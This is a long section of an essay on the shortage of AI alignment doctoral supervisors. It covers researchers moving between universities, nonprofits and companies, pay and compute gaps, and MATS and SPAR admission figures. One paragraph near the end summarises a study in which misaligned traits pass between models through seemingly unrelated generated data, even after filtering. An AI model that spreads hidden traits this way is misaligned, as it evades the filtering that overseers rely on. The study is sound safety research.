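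The careers of Berkeley's graduates are a small independent check. At least four of CHAI's doctoral students (Hendrycks, Gleave, Chan and Filan) went to nonprofits, and none of them is known to have taken a faculty post since. Of the nine graduates whose first job was at a company, only Fisac is known to have become a professor, but five of the nine finished recently and have had little time to return.

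Some people move between safety organisations instead. Chris MacLeod, an engineer, has worked for FAR.AI, Redwood and METR, according to his profile, *Chris MacLeod*.

Senior researchers have similar options. Geoffrey Irving left DeepMind in December 2023 to become a research director at what is now the UK AI Security Institute. In *Reflections on AISI*, he calls the role his favourite job to date, but writes that he is leaving for family reasons and will start an alignment nonprofit near San Francisco. He could probably have supervised doctoral students well, but none of these organisations can award a doctorate.

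The junior level of many nonprofit staff probably explains part of the absence. Gleave and colleagues write that Redwood, Apollo, METR and the Alignment Research Center often rely on fairly junior researchers. A junior researcher without a doctorate would have to earn one, and then publish enough to compete for a post, before returning to a university as a professor.

### Moves out of universities

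Daniel Murfet was a mathematician at the University of Melbourne. He had worked on algebraic geometry and mathematical logic before turning to statistical learning theory, the mathematics of how models learn from data. He writes in MATS's *Daniel Murfet (Dan)* that he left academia in early 2025 to direct research at Timaeus, an AI safety nonprofit. 80,000 Hours still listed him as a potential supervisor in November 2025.

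Murfet had already been training people in research related to safety. Liam Carroll wrote a master's thesis under him in 2021 on phase transitions in neural networks, which are abrupt changes in what a network has learned. Carroll used singular learning theory, which Murfet brought to AI, to study why networks generalise beyond their training data. He then did independent research on a grant and, according to Gradient Institute's *Liam Carroll*, now develops tools for checking the safety of AI systems. The nonprofit Timaeus helps fund his job at the institute, but future students like him will have to earn their degrees elsewhere.

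Melbourne can fill Murfet's post, unlike a university whose professor is on leave. But he was a mathematician who became interested in AI safety, and a mathematics department would have no particular reason to look for that interest in his replacement.

After a Berkeley doctorate and a period at Google DeepMind, Adam Gleave founded the nonprofit FAR.AI and became its chief executive. He had never held a professorship, so universities lost only a possible supervisor. FAR.AI was founded in July 2022 and has grown to more than 30 staff, with over 40 papers, according to one of its job advertisements, *Research Scientist*. Gleave therefore directs far more people than a professor with six doctoral students.

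This is consistent with Gleave's advice that more people in AI safety should take a doctorate. He and his co-authors write that someone with a distinctive agenda and entrepreneurial ability is well placed to start an organisation, which fits his own case. They see a doctorate as valuable mainly because it teaches people to develop such an agenda.

FAR.AI now also competes for people a university department would want to hire. Another of its advertisements, *Research Lead*, is for a leader with an agenda good enough to attract strong colleagues. That description could almost fit a good candidate for a professorship, but at FAR.AI the person would lead employees and would not need to teach.

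The table lists these moves alongside the main leaves of absence and returns since 2019. It omits Fisac, whose dates are uncertain, and professors such as Steinhardt who kept their university posts while running a nonprofit.

| Researcher | From | To | Date | Kind of move | First-hand source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pavel Izmailov | OpenAI, then Anthropic | NYU, while still at Anthropic | Autumn 2025 | Return | Izmailov |
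| Sahar Abdelnabi | Microsoft | Research institutes in Tübingen | 1 October, probably 2025 | Borderline return | Abdelnabi |
| David Duvenaud | Anthropic | Toronto | October 2024 | End of a leave | His CV |
| Samuel Bowman | NYU | Anthropic | 2022 | Leave | His older NYU page |
| Adam Gleave | Berkeley, as a doctoral student | FAR.AI | July 2022 | Graduate founding a nonprofit | *Research Scientist* |
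| Anca Dragan | Berkeley | Google DeepMind | About 2023 | Leave | Her talk |
| Daniel Murfet | Melbourne | Timaeus | Early 2025 | Departure | MATS |
| David Krueger | Montreal | Evitable | Founded 2025, on leave 2026 | Leave | His launch post |

Three alignment-focused professors are on leave from their universities, and Murfet has left his altogether. Universities gained Izmailov part-time and, if a research institute counts, Abdelnabi, but neither came from a nonprofit.

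### Pay and computing

Recent job advertisements give some idea of the difference in pay. Google DeepMind's *Research Engineer, AGI Safety and Alignment, DeepMind* (2026) lists $174,000 to $253,000 a year, plus equity. UC Berkeley's *Assistant Research Scientist AI Safety Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence* lists $124,200 to $156,000 for a job at CHAI. Berkeley's maximum is $18,000 below DeepMind's minimum, before equity. The Berkeley job also lasts only one year unless the centre extends it.

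British university pay is lower still. University of Oxford's *Research Assistant on AI Safety* (2026) lists a salary of £35,681 to £39,424 for a researcher in Gal's group, on a contract that ends in October 2027. None of the three jobs is a professorship, and the Oxford one is the most junior, but someone without a faculty offer could take a post like these while building the record needed to get one.

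Gleave and colleagues warn that leaving a company job for a doctorate means a "massive" pay cut, which feels worse than coming straight from an undergraduate degree, when a stipend feels like an improvement. They suggest keeping to a strict budget while still earning the company salary. The pay cut matters most to engineers who might become professors, because they face several years on a stipend before they can apply for faculty jobs.

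A researcher who returns also loses computing power. FAR.AI tells applicants that it pays competitive salaries and has a sizeable cluster, but that a for-profit lab may better suit people who can work only with the largest clusters or who need equity in a fast-growing company. A new professor may have much less computing power than FAR.AI, and Krueger's Cambridge lab was short of processors.

Access to the most advanced models can be harder to replace than computing power. Outside researchers can study models that a company lets them query or whose weights are public, but they generally cannot examine or change the training of a company's best model. Izmailov's work on weak-to-strong generalisation depended on OpenAI letting its staff train GPT-4 on another model's answers. Researchers who need such access have good reason to stay at a company or to combine a job there with a professorship,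 as Izmailov and Grosse do.

A joint position also reduces the loss of pay, but it leaves the professor less time for students. For alignment supervision, a half-time professor with company access may still be better than no professor, especially at a university like NYU, whose main alignment professor is on leave.

### Getting hired

Universities hire professors largely for the research they have led and published. Gleave and colleagues think company leaders often set the research agenda, so contributors may get little practice developing their own ideas. They also advise people who take such a job before a doctorate to check that it will let them publish and earn a strong recommendation letter. Future professors need both too, so the researchers best placed to return are probably those whose employers let them lead projects and publish the results.

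Izmailov and Abdelnabi fit this description. Izmailov won an outstanding paper award at ICML, a leading machine-learning conference, in 2022, before he worked at OpenAI. His alignment work there was public. Abdelnabi shared one of four best paper awards at a major language-processing conference in 2025, which accepted more than 3,000 papers. Much of a safety researcher's work for a company, such as testing a model before release, may never appear in a form that a hiring committee can judge.

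The hiring calendar adds to the delay. American departments usually take applications in the autumn, interview candidates over the winter and spring, and have the new professor start the following autumn. Companies can make offers at any time. Someone who decides in January to leave a company may have to wait about twenty months to start as a professor, and could well accept another job in the meantime.

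In *Career Update*, the security researcher Nicholas Carlini wrote that he was leaving Google to work on safety and security at Anthropic for a year. He thought he might then do independent research, join academia or stay at Anthropic.

Attitudes on both sides have also discouraged moves. In Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, Krueger recalls that most academics dismissed alignment as "very fringe" until quite recently. Saphra likens their reaction to suspicion of someone "trying to recruit you to their religion".

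Some safety researchers distrust universities in return. One commenter on the post by Gleave, Ortega and McGowan objected that many doctorates teach bad methods and unclear writing and sometimes encourage fraud, and thought almost any other job was better preparation for research than a doctorate under a poor advisor. Gleave agreed that students should avoid such labs, but he had seen plenty of people with flawed advisors become good researchers. He added that even an ordinary doctorate teaches basic habits, such as repeating an experiment and reporting how uncertain the result is. He often found these habits missing from safety research by people who had neither a doctorate nor close mentoring from an experienced researcher.

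Another commenter thought a few people in the community had a "chip on their shoulder" about academia, which the commenter considered the only system able to produce good researchers at scale in the next few years. If so, the people who most doubt universities are turning down a chance to improve the training they criticise. Gleave's reply also suggests that an experienced researcher could bring back to a university high standards for experiments and the judgement, which most departments lack, about which safety problems matter.

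### The case for returning

Izmailov went to NYU to pursue exploratory ideas that the major labs often overlook, according to *The Evaluators Are Being Evaluated* (2026), The MAD Podcast's notes to an interview with him. The notes also mention his new paper on "epiplexity", which questions Shannon entropy, the standard measure of information. A professor and a doctoral student can reasonably spend years on a theoretical project like this, even though it may never improve a company's next model.

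Duvenaud went back to Toronto for a similar freedom, but he already had tenure there. A researcher who starts as an assistant professor cannot count on the same freedom, because they have to win grants and then tenure. Izmailov reduced that risk by keeping his company job. Neither man chose the university mainly to teach, though both gain students who can work on subjects that companies neglect.

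Recruiting students should not be difficult. Saphra told Transformer that safety had become a "super, super hot topic" in universities and that academia was "not hurting for students". A professor with experience at a leading company would probably attract more good applicants than they could supervise, as Hadfield-Menell seems to do at MIT.

Researchers' expectations about AI progress matter more. Gleave and colleagues think five years of training looks much better if transformative AI is ten years away, since that would leave about five years to contribute. Krueger, who thinks there is far less time than that, is on leave to campaign. When Izmailov joined NYU, he acknowledged that unaligned AGI could endanger humanity but told NYU Tandon that "achieving AGI is going to be harder than many people think". Someone who holds that view can more easily justify taking on students who will finish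 in the 2030s.

A returning researcher has to look further ahead than a student does. Someone who applies for American faculty posts this autumn would start in 2027, admit a first doctoral student that year or the next, and see that student graduate around 2033 or 2034. But students can do useful work before they graduate. Casper, for example, helped write most of the papers that Hadfield-Menell's group listed while he was a doctoral student. Short timelines are therefore a stronger reason against becoming a professor to train future supervisors than against becoming one to direct research.

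## Whether the shortage of supervisors eased

In May 2021 Gleave wrote in his Long-Term Future Fund report on the grant to Krueger's lab that the shortage might soon ease by itself. Senior safety researchers were graduating in increasing numbers, and many wanted faculty posts. He also had the impression, "by no means rigorous", that the number of doctoral candidates was growing more slowly than before. If mentors became plentiful, Krueger's lab would matter less than Gleave hoped.

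### What became of the forecast

Gleave presented this only as a possibility, and the first reason looked sound at the time. Krueger and Hadfield-Menell both started faculty posts that year. But few graduates followed them into such posts. Of the 18 traced from Berkeley's centre, only four or five are now professors.

At the end of 2021 there were at least five alignment-focused professors: Russell, Dragan, Steinhardt, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell. There are now seven, and most of the additions are established professors who moved into the subject, not the new graduates Gleave had expected.

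The second reason proved wrong. Transformer reported in late 2025 that applications to MATS had risen about twentyfold in three years. Much of that growth probably followed the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, which was hard to foresee when the forecast was made in 2021.

Gleave's view had changed by 14 March 2024, when Gleave and colleagues published their post urging more people to take doctorates. They said that one of the field's key talent bottlenecks was research leads, who can develop an agenda and supervise juniors on it. They thought most beginners need at least an hour of mentoring every other week, and that few people have both the skill and the time to give it.

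### How much demand has grown

AI safety organisations had about 300 full-time-equivalent technical staff in 2022 and about 600 in September 2025, according to an informal count. The compiler used an AI research tool to find organisations, then visited their websites to estimate the staff of each. The method is rough, and the list includes Apart Research twice, once with 10 people and once with 40.

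The count is least reliable for universities. About 130 of the 620 people on the list are in university groups, including 15 under Krueger at Cambridge, although he had already left the university. The list has no group at Toronto or Princeton. A reader who works on technical safety at a university objected that many people do such work without calling it AI safety. The compiler agreed that the count would miss, for example, a language-model researcher who spends half their time on alignment.

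Organisations founded in 2023 or later account for about 240 of the 620 people on the list. Only one of these organisations is listed under a professor's name, Shi Feng's group at George Washington University, which has three people. Most of the new jobs were therefore in places that cannot award doctorates.

Staff numbers measure demand for doctoral supervisors only indirectly, because many staff already have a doctorate or do not want one. There seems to be no public count of applications for alignment doctorates, so the direct evidence is mostly anecdotal. *Why You Shouldn’t Do a PhD*, by someone who left a technical safety doctorate in Germany, opens with the observation that many students who want to work on AI safety plan to do a doctorate. Applications for American computing doctorates have risen, but alignment's share of them is unknown.

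Programmes that offer short mentored projects publish better figures. MATS accepted 33 per cent of applicants in summer 2022, the first time it took open applications, and 4.3 per cent in summer 2025. In summer 2026 it made 126 offers to 2,203 applicants, or 5.7 per cent, according to MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?*

Mentors reviewed 804 people and ranked 189 of them. The 63 who were ranked but got no offer went on a waiting list. They are the clearest cases of suitable people without a place, and there were half as many of them as offers. The low admission rate therefore does not mean that mentors turned away nineteen good applicants for every one they took.

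The true number is probably higher. An automated scoring stage removed 1,187 applicants before any mentor saw the applications, partly because mentors could not have reviewed every application. Some of those applicants may have been as good as the ones who got through.

Applications to SPAR, the part-time remote programme, are spread unevenly. In autumn 2025 its most popular project received 249 applications and its least popular five, according to SPAR's *Advice for applying*. People who applied to one or two projects had a 13 per cent chance of getting a place, against 33 per cent for those who applied to six to ten. Keener applicants probably send more applications, so the difference overstates how much an extra application helps. SPAR says its mentors often have more strong applicants than places, but part of the shortage is of famous mentors rather than mentors in general. The same is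 probably true of doctorates, where Hadfield-Menell receives more enquiries than he can answer while less well-known professors go unnoticed.

### Mentors are easier to add than supervisors

The supply of short-term mentors has grown much faster than the supply of alignment-focused professors.

| Measure | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Mentors at MATS, summer | 57 (2025) | 100 (2026) |
| Fellows at MATS, summer | 98 (2025) | 120 (2026) |
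| Projects at SPAR, spring | 46 (2025) | more than 130 (2026) |
| Alignment-focused professors in post | at least 5 (end of 2021) | 7 (October 2026) |

SPAR grew partly because it widened its scope. Its 2026 round added biosecurity to the AI safety, policy and strategy covered by its 46 projects a year earlier. MATS added mentors faster than fellows, so a lack of mentors is probably not the only limit on its size. Each place also costs money, as MATS offers fellows a $19,200 stipend, $24,000 worth of computing and free housing.

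There is also no lack of volunteers. In 2025, 115 people applied to be mentors at MATS, about twice as many as the program used. This supports the view of a commenter on Gleave and colleagues' post, who doubted that mentors' time was scarce and thought very many researchers would gladly give 30 minutes a week.

A short placement takes much less of a mentor's time than a doctorate. MATS fellows can expect at least an hour a week with their mentor for 10 to 12 weeks. Gleave and colleagues recommend that doctoral students get at least an hour every other week, which comes to about 140 hours over five and a half years, as much time as a dozen placements. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, has worked with about 60 MATS fellows. A professor who admitted 1.1 students a year, as in the example used to estimate capacity, would need more than fifty years to take on as many.

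MATS offers fellows extensions of six to twelve months and has recently accepted about 80 per cent of those who applied for one. With the longest extension, a fellow has about fifteen months in all, a little under a quarter of a typical American doctorate. Another commenter on Gleave's post, replying to the one who thought mentors plentiful, argued that good judgement about research probably takes years of mentoring.

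In the last quarter of 2025, technical organisations still lacked senior researchers who could supervise others, according to MATS interviews with 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders. Even when organisations have money to hire, each senior researcher can mentor only so many juniors before quality falls. Organisations therefore look for people who need little supervision, and promising beginners cannot get in.

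The interviews are good evidence of what employers complain about but weaker evidence of how large the shortage is. MATS calls its report a synthesis of impressions, and it raises money to train the people it found to be scarce. Some larger organisations also told MATS that internal headcount limits had stopped them from growing when they had the capacity to. In those cases, more supervisors would not have led to more jobs.

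MATS can find volunteer supervisors while employers are short of them, because supervising for an hour a week over one summer is a small commitment compared with managing an employee. Employers also said that three-month projects are often too short to distinguish independent researchers from those who do well only under close supervision. A doctoral supervisor has years to find out, but employers put little weight on most professors' references. One complaint was that "every professor says their students are brilliant". Employers give much more weight to a reference from a safety researcher they know, so a doctorate under an alignment-focused professor should help a graduate more than one under a professor outside the field.

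Student demand has also drawn professors into related subjects. Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe wrote in 2024 that the need for advisors had pushed some researchers in natural language processing towards interpretability, and that funders also needed people to give grants to. These professors' work is close to safety research, and they can teach existing methods from language research that newcomers often don't know. According to Transformer, language researchers complain that newly trained interpretability researchers reinvent such methods.

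### Are supervisors leaving for companies?

One commenter on the post by Gleave and colleagues wanted many more academics in computing, mathematics and physics to supervise safety students, but feared that the willing ones were "evaporating into industry positions". The commenter said universities were becoming less attractive because of pay, access to computing and growing corporatisation, and wondered how many doctoral students universities could produce each year this decade.

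The worry was justified, since Bowman and Dragan had already gone to companies when Gleave's post appeared. But the next two professors to leave, Murfet and Krueger, both chose nonprofits, and Duvenaud came back from Anthropic. No alignment-focused professor is known to have gone on leave to a company since the comment.

Company pay therefore explains only some of the losses, though it may also draw away graduates who would have become professors. The average computer science doctoral stipend is about a fifth of the median salary of OpenAI's technical staff, according to Transformer.

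### Will companies train more researchers than universities?

Another commenter offered to bet that companies would train many more alignment researchers than universities, though they were unhappy about that prospect. The first commenter asked whether that meant retraining people who already had a master's degree or doctorate, or teaching people with only a first degree. From what friends had said, Google and DeepMind did not seem to the first commenter like natural places to train researchers from scratch.

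Others replied that OpenAI and Anthropic often hire people without doctorates and give them some mentoring. One of them had published papers before joining OpenAI without any degree, and got advice there from a manager and many colleagues. This person warned against generalising from an unusual case. DeepMind had required doctorates of its research scientists, though apparently not of its research engineers. The person who offered the bet thought five years as a research engineer taught research skills about as well as most doctorates, and probably somewhat better.

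On numbers alone, the bet looks good. In the example, 40 active professors take on about 22 new alignment doctoral students a year, while MATS made 126 offers in a single summer. MATS is a nonprofit, but many of its mentors work at companies. In its largest group of mentors, researchers from Anthropic, OpenAI and Redwood pitch projects for fellows to choose from. MATS says 75 per cent of its alumni from before 2026 now work in alignment, transparency and security. Many of them would probably have entered the field without MATS, since it picks people who are already strong.

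Companies also train researchers, and some of the resulting work could form a chapter of a doctoral thesis. In one project from Anthropic's fellowship, researchers found that a model can pass on its traits through seemingly unrelated data. A model with a preference for owls generated sequences of numbers, and a second model trained on those numbers came to prefer owls too. Misaligned behaviour passed between models in the same way, even after rigorous filtering of the data, but only when both models started from the same base model.

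The MATS interviews suggest, however, that the first commenter was right to ask where the people come from. Organisations that cannot spare senior staff hire researchers who are already trained. The leading companies mostly use their own engineers, who have years of industry experience, to put safety methods into products. They may train good engineers and doctoral graduates as alignment researchers, but they seldom seem to start with beginners. Universities and short programmes do much of that earlier training, so the number of researchers at companies depends partly on how many people those institutions train. A third commenter suggested recruiting more people who already have doctorates, which would ease the pressure on alignment supervisors because professors in other subjects would have done the training.

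The bet also does not settle whether companies train people who can lead research. Gleave and colleagues point out that most research leads at companies have doctorates. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that papers went through an "enormous apparatus" of policy, communications and legal staff, and that this affected which projects people were willing to start. Doctoral students face fewer obstacles to choosing an awkward subject. But someone hired without a doctorate in March 2024 has had only two and a half years to develop, half the time Gleave and colleagues think a research lead needs, so it is too early to say that the company route has failed.

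AI tools may change which kind of training is scarce. Within two to five years, the organisations MATS interviewed expect to need fewer juniors to write code and run experiments, and more people with good judgement about what to study. They report that senior engineers already get more from AI tools than juniors do, because they notice badly designed code that juniors accept. If they are right, short programmes that mainly teach people to carry out experiments will matter less, and supervisors who can teach judgement over several years will matter more. MATS has not formally checked how well its similar 2024 report predicted events, its author told a reader.

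### What better data would show

Departments could publish their doctoral offer rates by research topic, since they already know what applicants say they want to study and which professor would supervise them. If applicants interested in alignment got offers much less often than equally strong applicants in the rest of AI, that would be evidence of a shortage of places specific to alignment. Similar rates would suggest that alignment applicants face the same crowding as everyone else in AI, which a few more alignment professors would hardly change. The comparison would be less accurate if some applicants didn't mention their interest in alignment or developed it later.

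Knowing how many students each supervisor has, and how many of those students work on alignment, would help identify the cause of the shortage. If alignment-focused professors have groups of three or four and say they could manage six, money or department rules are limiting their groups, and a funder could add places quickly. If their groups already have eight or ten students, only more professors would help. The 58 people on the 80,000 Hours list are few enough to survey.

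The most direct measure of the shortage would be the number of applicants whom professors rejected only for lack of room. Professors could report how many more students they would have admitted with unlimited places. Funders may already have some of this data. The Future of Life Institute's Buterin fellowship pays only students whose advisors confirm that they will support work on existential safety, so the institute could publish how many otherwise successful applicants failed to find such an advisor. Any total would have to count people instead of applications, because several departments may turn away the same strong applicant.
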